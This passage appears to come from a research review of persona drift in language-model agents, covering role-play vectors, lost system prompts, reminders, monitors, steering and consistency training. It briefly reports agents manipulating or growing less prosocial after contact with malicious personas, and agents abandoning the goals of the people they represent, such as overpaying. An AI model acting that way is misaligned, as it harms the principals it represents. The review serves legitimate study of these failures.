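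A feature that made the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for all four roles, including a dog. In stories, nearly all the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples. Two other features were active mostly in role-play and stories. Suppressing them brought back the Assistant's way of speaking, so the model sounded like an assistant trying to play a character.

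If hostile roles work in the same way, a model playing a villain can revert by simply ceasing to act, without acquiring a new character. A researcher could easily test this by asking one copy of a model to be the villain and another to write the villain's lines in a story, then checking which villain stays in character longer.

The contrast between roles and stories is probably less sharp than it appears from these figures. In the role-play samples, users were expressing emotions to the character, whereas a request for a story gives the model nobody to comfort, so a feature for comforting users would be expected to stay inactive. None of the four roles was hostile, and the samples were only 50 tokens long, so the study provides little evidence about whether a model would keep to a villain role over many turns. Danilov and colleagues did confirm their main findings on a second small model,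 Llama 3.1 8B.

### The user-role vector

The "user" direction that Jeong and colleagues found is closer to the situation of a simulated customer. They call it the user-role vector and calculate it as

v = (1/N) Σ [h(d, user) − h(d, assistant)]

where N is the number of dialogues. The term h(d, user) is the internal activity at one layer of the model as it begins to reflect on dialogue d from the user's perspective, and h(d, assistant) is the same for the assistant's perspective. They used 720 dialogues, spread evenly over 24 kinds of conversation. Each dialogue appears on both sides of the subtraction, so its subject largely cancels out.

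Traits such as accommodating and cooperative pointed in the opposite direction to the vector, which fits the idea that a model that stops playing a customer starts to accommodate the other side. But a few traits one might expect of an assistant, including deferential and patient, pointed slightly toward the user.

Adding demographic details about the user to the prompt raised average activity along the vector but made it decline more steeply over the turns. Evidently, a prompt can strengthen a role at first without making it last.

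Jeong and colleagues also tested whether simulated users were more realistic when activity along the vector was higher. They analysed 3,150 simulated conversations in which a student gets help with maths, and compared them with what real students had written. The correlation between activity and overall realism was 0.43, so activity accounted for about 18% of the variation. Controlling for the length of the replies lowered the correlation to 0.31.

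The correlation was 0.52 for writing style but only 0.20 for students' behaviour, such as how they worked through problems. Because an opponent's aim shows up in its behaviour, the vector is probably better at indicating when a model has stopped writing like an opponent than when it has stopped pursuing the opponent's aim. Lower activity along the vector also doesn't always mean worse role-play. Detailed user profiles made the simulated students much more realistic, but in another set of conversations, full profiles slightly reduced this activity.

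The results come mainly from one 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with limited checks on others. Larger models may represent users differently. The decline in "user" activity also can't show how a model would represent an opponent, because a maths student wants the assistant's help.

### When the persona leaves the system prompt

Developers train models to give some parts of a prompt more authority than others, so whether a model keeps a role may depend on where the role's description appears. Fraile Navarro could study this because the software fault removed Paul's persona from the system prompt after the first turn. The agents still had the full conversation, including an opening exchange in character.

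The agents received between 1 and 15 automated check-in messages before a person wrote to them. Without the persona prompt, all 10 agents failed in at least one way after just one check-in, for example by treating Paul as someone else or not recognising that the person was talking to them. All 10 also failed after 15 check-ins. Fraile Navarro originally suspected that the repeated check-ins were displacing the persona, but 46 tests with the prompt in place produced no failures.

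Restoring the persona prompt before the person wrote prevented the failure in 10 out of 10 sessions. In another five sessions, the agent lost the persona but recovered it within the same conversation once the prompt was restored. Gradual dilution is a poor explanation for the failure, since one short message triggered it and fourteen more messages didn't make it more common.

The loss of the persona didn't always show when the prompt was missing. None of 20 agents treated Paul as somebody else if they had first had a conversation with a person that often referred to the persona. The conversation may have kept them in the role, much as Xiang's account would suggest. However, this result may overstate how well Paul survived, because the agents in the experiment that didn't mention Paul's name also seemed normal until someone asked who they were.

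It is also unclear how much of the reversion to Claude was due to training. After the fault, the system prompt still contained more than 27,000 characters of instructions from Claude Code, the coding assistant on which the agents ran. Those instructions also assigned the agents an assistant role, so the agents may have been following them instead of falling back on training. Testing an agent with a blank system prompt would help to settle this.

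All these experiments used Claude Opus 4.5 and one software setup. They show that a persona in the conversation can't always replace one in the system prompt, which matters to developers whose software resumes old sessions. But they can't explain drift that happens while the system prompt is still in place.

### The assistant also drifts

The main objection to the trained-default explanation is that models can drift away from the Assistant even when no role is assigned. Lu and colleagues assigned their three models no role and had another model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help, but drifted well away from it during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever of three other models played the user.

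The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on what the user has just said, and much less on where the model was before. If the model were being pulled steadily back to the default, its previous position would matter a lot. The finding suggests that the buyer's requests could be decisive for a model playing an opponent. A model playing the seller may return to being an assistant at turn two if the buyer asks for a comparison table, yet still be in role at turn twenty if the buyer hurls abuse.

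Emotional users can make a model more theatrical. Danilov and colleagues found that one of their role-play features was sometimes active when Gemma had no role to play. It was active in 23% of replies to users who expressed stress and 16% of replies to angry users, compared with 4% overall. In some of these replies, Gemma added stage directions or unusually vivid language.

*ContextEcho* reports that models became less assistant-like in manner during coding, the kind of work that kept Lu's models close to their default. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model may say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but choose Python after a long coding session. The researchers had 23 models continue from points in a real session with 1,242 user turns, and compared their answers with those they gave after meaningless filler of the same length. In 17 of the models, the real session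 lowered the score for assistant-like manner by at least 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 3.

The filler control shows that a long context alone doesn't produce the change. Excerpts from unrelated coding sessions and shuffled excerpts produced a similar change, so the particular history of the session mattered little. Across a larger collection of 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards, which also counts against slow dilution as an explanation, at least for this kind of drift.

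The shift may be partly imitation. All 23 models continued from a transcript written by Claude, so some of them may have adopted Claude's manner instead of losing their own. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the judge. On the larger collection, five judges disagreed about whether the average shift was positive, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed more on which models shifted most. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. The models still identified as AI when asked, so the shift was mainly in how freely they expressed preferences.

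The disagreement between *ContextEcho* and Lu and colleagues about coding may be smaller than it appears. Lu and colleagues measured internal activity in conversations of at most 15 turns, while *ContextEcho* scored answers to personal questions after much longer sessions. A model could stay close to the Assistant internally and still give less guarded answers when asked about its favourite language.

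Interacting with other agents doesn't always make models kinder. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents with default, benevolent and malicious personas played against one another. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 became less prosocial on many measures, and Llama's score for Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others, rose by 36 points. A universal pull toward helpfulness would have made both models more prosocial.

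Whether an agent returns to the assistant default therefore depends on the model, the subject and the conversation partner. An agent can also leave the default without being assigned a role.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most plausible explanation at present is that competing content in the conversation weakens the role, and the model then falls back on what it would do without an assigned role in that conversation. There is much less evidence that training specifically weakens hostile roles during a conversation. Jun and colleagues' comparison of training stages suggests that preference training makes villains less convincing, but they scored whole scenes, so the models may have played the villains poorly from the start rather than drifted out of the role.

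A researcher could give the same persona to a base model and to the assistant made from it by post-training. If both lose the persona at the same rate, post-training isn't necessary for the loss. If only the assistant becomes more helpful as it drifts, post-training probably determines the direction of the drift.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that base models make better simulated users because they avoid the uniform, assistant-like language of post-trained models. Base models are therefore a promising comparison, though not a perfectly neutral one, since Lu and colleagues found helpful characters in them too.

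Base models also need a different input format. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compares four versions of Olmo 3 7B, from the base model to the finished assistant, on 1,652 situations in which someone needs advice. The finished assistant gave far fewer Stoic responses than human advisers did. But the three post-trained versions received their instructions in a chat format and the base model didn't, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training and format. The apparent loss of variety also depended on which model judged the answers. A fairer test would give every version the conversation as a plain transcript, and also run the post-trained versions in the chat format to measure the format's effect.

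**Kind and hostile personas equally far from the default.** *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) was designed to compare kind and hostile personas directly. The researchers placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where water is scarce. Their personas range from deeply helpful to ruthless, and each agent can revise a description of its own values and moral limits. The researchers predict that ruthless agents will add limits that protect others more often than helpful agents will add antisocial ones.

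Ng and colleagues can't yet test this with their pilot. In one set of runs, the seven ruthless agents added nine limits in total when water cost least, one at a higher cost and none at the highest. Those totals include limits of every kind, not only ones that protect others, and most agents died before the end. Ng and colleagues point out that a ruthless agent might also add limits because of scarcity, or because it is prompted to compare its original and current descriptions. They haven't yet run the version without personas, which would help separate these causes from training.

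Even in that version, ruthless agents could change more than helpful ones if every persona faded at the same rate, because Haiku's default is probably much closer to a helpful persona than to a ruthless one.

Suppose a model's default warmth is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. A fair comparison would use two personas equally far from that default, a kind one at 9 and a hostile one at 3. If the influence of their prompts is simply fading, both should move the same distance back, perhaps to 8 and 4. If training works against hostility, the hostile persona should move further, perhaps to 5, while the kind one stays near 9. Lu's angel and demon would be a natural first pair to test, although a researcher would need to check that what they say is also equally unusual.

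The same design could test whether a model keeps to an assigned aim. A charming seller and a rude seller would both be instructed to hold out for $90. If only the rude seller starts to accept less, the hostile manner is probably making the aim harder to keep. If both do, either the model is drifting from the aim regardless of manner or the buyer is persuasive.

A seller paired with buyers from different model families should end up in much the same place each time if it is returning to its own default, and in different places if it is copying the buyer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports this kind of comparison for debates. Its measure of influence is 0 if an agent finishes where it does when debating a copy of itself, and 1 if it finishes where its partner does when debating a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. Haiku's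 partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku tends to do.

Those figures suggest that both the model and its partner matter, but they overstate the partner's influence. If two models' endings differed only by chance, an agent would average 0.5 on this measure even with no influence from its partner, so the gap between Haiku and GPT-4.1 nano is more informative than either score. The agents also moved a long way in directions unrelated to their partners' usual endings, and neither copying nor a return to their own endings explains this movement.

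An opponent from a different model family is still an assistant, since nearly every widely used chat model has had similar training. At least one opponent should therefore be a person or a script that stays hostile through the last turn.

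## Ways to keep an opponent in role

If competing content in a conversation weakens a role, repeating the role should help. Developers can also make an agent state its role in every reply, change how the model processes its prompt, or train it to stay consistent. All of these methods have worked to some degree, but researchers have tried few of them on models playing opponents.

### Reminders

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* has the most thorough comparison of reminders. The researchers ran 1,000 conversations with reminders, in addition to the 200 in which simulated students with ADHD lost most of their symptoms. Software added each reminder to the student's context just before the student's next reply and deleted it afterwards. The friend in the conversation never saw the reminders.

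As a reminder, some students received their whole persona prompt again. Others received two sentences telling them to remember the persona and reflect it naturally. For the rest, a separate model, the monitor, wrote a new instruction about whatever the student was getting wrong. On the fixed schedule, students got reminders after the second, fourth and sixth of the seven ratings. With adaptive timing, a student got a reminder only if its score had moved by about 4.3 points or more since the first rating.

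| Reminder | Timing | First score (of 54) | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | Adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | Adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Monitor's instruction | Adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages cover only the decline after the second rating, because no student got a reminder before then. Students without reminders had already lost roughly 8 points by then. Over the whole conversation, students with a monitor lost 7.7 points, 61% less than the 19.9 lost by students without reminders.

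The effect of a reminder wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, students who received the whole persona gained an average of 0.8 points between ratings with a reminder in between and lost 5.2 points without one. The 5.2-point average includes the steep drop at the start. If that drop was about 8 points, as it was without reminders, the students still lost an average of almost 4 points in each later interval without a reminder. The last scheduled reminder came just before the last rating, so the final scores make the fixed schedules look somewhat better than they were.

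Five scheduled reminders worked only slightly better than three, though the researchers ran those conversations separately. The two-sentence reminder had no clear effect on students with moderate symptoms. That reminder leaves the model to work out what the persona would do next, which may be harder when the persona is subtle. The same problem could arise with a seller who is polite but firm.

Repeating the whole persona adds only a paragraph of text each time, and the researchers recommend doing so on a fixed schedule as a simple baseline.

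### Instructions from a monitor

The four judge models regularly rate the student's symptoms. When the total has moved far enough from the first rating, the monitor receives the persona, the last four messages and a table showing each symptom's first rating (the target), current rating and the difference between them. The monitor identifies symptoms that the student is showing too little or too much, then writes two to four sentences of advice suited to the conversation. A monitor for the bicycle seller might write, "You have come down $12 and got nothing for it. Ask for something in return before you lower the price again."

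With the same reminders, adaptive timing did not reliably change the overall rate of decline compared with the fixed schedule. Adaptive reminders always come late because the software reacts only after the student has drifted. Students also drifted so often that they typically got four or five reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. A different threshold might do better, so the result applies to this trigger and not to adaptive timing in general.

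The researchers rightly call the 87% result exploratory. They did not test the monitor's instructions on a fixed schedule. The method also combines several parts, including the recent conversation, the symptom ratings, a freshly written instruction and a second model, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered. In addition, the monitor relied on the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure final success, so students may have learned to display those symptoms on the questionnaire without becoming more faithful to the persona in other ways.

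Another problem with adapting the method to opponents is that the monitor is meant to restore the student's first rating, not the persona in the prompt. If a seller adopted its role weakly and opened at $65, the monitor would help keep it at $65.

A monitor also adds a lot of work. Each conversation needed 28 ratings for only 14 student replies, in addition to what the monitor itself did. Bargaining might take less work to monitor, since a short program can read the price in a message.

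### Replies that state the role

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried to prevent echoing by making every reply fill in two fields:

```
role: a short description of the agent's identity or role
message: the complete response to the other agent
```

An agent representing a hotel customer might write "customer booking a room" in the first field and a counteroffer in the second. The software passes only the second field to the hotel. The method may work because the agent writes down whom it represents just before it speaks.

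With this format, agents echoed in about 9% of conversations. The improvement is probably smaller than a comparison with the overall rates suggests, because the test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers left out Gemini 2.5, including the Flash version that echoed most, because the Gemini models had trouble combining tools with structured replies.

The extra field adds only a few words to each reply. But it can't keep an agent pursuing its goal, because an agent can describe its role correctly and still make a bad deal. The Claude customer that paid $25 over budget could easily have written "customer" in every reply.

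The same researchers also tried refreshing each agent's identity every few turns, which made matters worse. Their software added a heading about reasserting identity and a line such as "You are a customer agent" to the end of the agent's latest message in its history. The agents began writing the heading themselves, as if it were part of their normal style, and the other agent could see it. In one case, a customer told the hotel "You're all set for your stay", offered further help, and then declared itself a customer agent.

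The refresh resembles the reminders that worked for the simulated students, but the software placed it differently. The students' reminders came from outside, just before a reply, and then disappeared. The customers' reminders stayed in the record as the agent's own words, and models tend to continue patterns in their own earlier text. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

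### A separate view of the conversation for each agent

Luo and Laban's system, SPASM, relabels the conversation history for each agent. It stores each message once, with a neutral record of who wrote it. Before an agent replies, the software makes it a copy in which its own messages are labeled "self" and the other agent's are labeled "partner", with the words and their order unchanged.

Suppose the buyer writes, "I can't go above $60." The seller's copy attributes this to its partner, and the buyer's copy attributes it to itself.

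The new labels eliminated the echoing that human raters had found and also reduced persona drift. Luo and Laban tested drift with 50 personas and three conversations each, asking the agents about their values, how they cope with stress and what motivates them. Their cosine measure of drift fell by 0.024 to 0.042 for values and coping. For motivation, it fell by 0.031 with GPT-4o-mini but by less than 0.01 with Qwen and DeepSeek, and the DeepSeek reduction could easily be due to chance.

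The method adds little overhead because it needs no extra model or training. It is likely to help most where agents share one transcript, which the Salesforce agents did not do.

### More attention to the prompt

Developers who can change a model's internal calculations have other options. Li and colleagues proposed an early one in 2024, called split-softmax, to counter the shrinking share of attention that goes to the system prompt. In every attention head, it replaces the prompt's share π with

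π′ = πᵏ

where k is a number between 0 and 1, and it scales down the attention to everything else so that the total is still 1. At k = 1, nothing changes. At k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and a share of 1% becomes 10%. The first is a fivefold increase and the second a tenfold one, so the correction gets stronger as attention fades.

Split-softmax was compared with two alternatives on LLaMA2-chat-70B. One repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, *classifier-free guidance*, runs the model twice for each word, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. This second method worked remarkably well in the first round but much less well later, even though it pushes the model away from what it would say by default in the same conversation. It may be better suited to weak adoption than to drift.

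All three methods made the model worse at other things, which Li and colleagues measured by interrupting conversations with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax generally kept agents at least as close to their prompts as the alternatives did. It was better than repetition early in a conversation and worse later. Repetition also takes up a lot of the context window, while split-softmax uses none but needs access to the model's internals. The comparison used only five prompts, in 20 pairings, and the model is now very old.

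### Steering toward the user's role

Jeong and colleagues tested whether their user-role vector could make a simulated user more realistic. They added the vector to the internal activity of Qwen 3.5 9B while the model played a maths student. At the strongest setting, the added vector was 30% as large as the activity itself.

Steering raised realism only from 2.61 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. All of the gain came from writing style, while the score for how the student behaved stayed at 3.13. A prompt that described the individual student and the length of the real messages reached 3.50 without any steering.

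The unchanged score for behaviour conceals some large shifts.

| Students' messages that showed | Real students | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistakes | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarification question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering made misunderstandings about as common as they are among real students. But it exaggerated doubt and mistakes, and hardly affected the excessive number of questions.

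Steering also blurred the differences between students. When the prompt described a student's writing style, strong steering lowered overall realism from 3.49 to 3.20. The vector represents users in general, so pushing a model toward it can make every character more like an average user. For example, a cold, well-prepared buyer could become vague and confused.

A hard bargainer also has to know when to walk away, which steering didn't teach the model. Jeong and colleagues had it read real eight-turn conversations and predict, turn by turn, when the user would give up. With strong steering, it predicted an early exit in 67% of conversations, up from 48%. The model often predicted that the user would leave after the first turn, and it identified the right turn in 4.4% of conversations both with and without strong steering. Moderate steering raised this slightly, to 5.9%.

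Jeong and colleagues suggest that steering strength could vary with the conversation instead of staying fixed. A steering vector made for opponents, by contrasting competitive and cooperative reflections on the same negotiation, might also be more suitable than one made for users.

### Training for consistency

Unlike reminders and steering, training changes the model's parameters. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used it in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* to keep simulated people in role. These included patients with depression, whom ordinary models sometimes "cure" after a single turn. The researchers turned to training because the model was often inconsistent even after they reminded it of its role at every step of a conversation and had it try again when it dropped the role.

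They measured consistency in three ways, each with a judge model that answers yes (1) or no (0).

- *Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of an agent's lines that fit its prompt.
- *Line-to-line consistency* is the share of its lines, after the first, that contradict nothing it said earlier.
- *Q&A consistency* is the share of questions about the persona for which the conversation so far implies the same answer as the prompt.

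If P is the prompt and r₁ to r_T are the agent's lines, prompt-to-line consistency is

C = [J(P, r₁) + J(P, r₂) + … + J(P, r_T)] / T

where J is the judge's verdict. During training, the agent talks to a partner whose parameters stay fixed, the judge scores each line, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring lines more likely. Abdulhai and colleagues trained models to play a patient, a student and a chat partner, and report that inconsistency fell by more than 55%. If 8 of a seller's 20 lines had contradicted its prompt, a reduction of 55% would leave between 3 and 4.

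The choice of reward would matter a lot for an opponent. Line-to-line consistency would give a perfect score to a seller that is far too mild throughout, but penalize one that says it won't go below $85 and later sensibly accepts $80. Prompt-to-line consistency avoids both problems if the prompt states the real minimum price, but the agent still learns to score well with a model judge, which may miss some kinds of errors. Training also needs access to the model's parameters and many scored conversations.

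In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few tests of a remedy under real opposition. They trained simulated customers to reason before each reply about what the other agent wanted, what they themselves cared about and what to do next. The customers also tracked their own trust, emotion and patience. The training rewarded them for spotting and countering manipulation.

The researchers then tested the customers in 220 situations where an agent used one of 11 tactics, such as false urgency, to try to make them abandon their goals or accept a poor deal.

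| Customer's model | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 31.4% |
| Trained 8B model | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 12.3% |
| Trained 32B model | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no special training | 4.1% |

Most of the improvement came from letting the model reason before it replied. Training helped further, but DeepSeek-R1 did just as well without that training. By contrast, reasoning hardly reduced echoing and didn't make models better at playing villains. Reasoning may help an agent hold to a goal more than it helps the agent keep up a manner or an identity. But the test scored replies individually, so it shows that these customers can resist pressure in a single reply, not that they would keep resisting over a long negotiation.

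### What a remedy shows about the cause

Suppose the bicycle seller has lowered its price from $90 to $72, and a reminder brings it back to $88. The model could evidently still pursue its aim but had been giving it less weight. The recovery doesn't show whether this happened because the prompt's influence faded, because the model received a stream of polite requests, or because it was trained to help, since a reminder would counteract all three.

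A reminder is also a new instruction, so it might lead even a model that was never assigned the hard-seller role to ask for $88. If so, the recovery wouldn't show that any of the original role had survived. A researcher could check this by giving the same reminder, at the same turn, to a copy of the model with no earlier persona.

Comparing reminders is more informative. If two sentences pointing to the prompt worked as well as repeating the prompt, the model could presumably still retrieve the role. If only specific advice worked, the model would seem to have trouble applying the role to the situation. In the results for the students, the monitor's advice did best, which supports the second explanation, but this is weak evidence because the monitor had so many other advantages.

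The success of the new labels in SPASM is similarly ambiguous evidence about what causes role failures. Luo and Laban suggest that a feedback loop may also contribute. One agent gives a little advice, the other replies with advice, and both come to treat it as normal for the conversation. Clear labels could weaken this loop as well as prevent the initial confusion. The success of consistency training is even weaker evidence about the cause, because enough training might override a habit wherever it came from.

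Hardly any of these experiments involved an adversarial persona. The students were talking to a friend, and the patients to a counsellor. The customers in the echoing study had aims that conflicted with the seller's, but the test of declared roles measured how often they echoed, not what they paid. Zhang and colleagues' customers faced a manipulative agent, but their role was to resist it, not to gain an advantage over it.

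A direct test would give copies of a model playing a tough seller different reminders at the same turn: one about its gruff manner, one about whom it represents, and one about its price. A scripted buyer would then keep asking for a discount. The buyer's last offer should be worth accepting, because a reminder to hold out for $90 could also make the seller refuse $72 for a bicycle it values at only $50.
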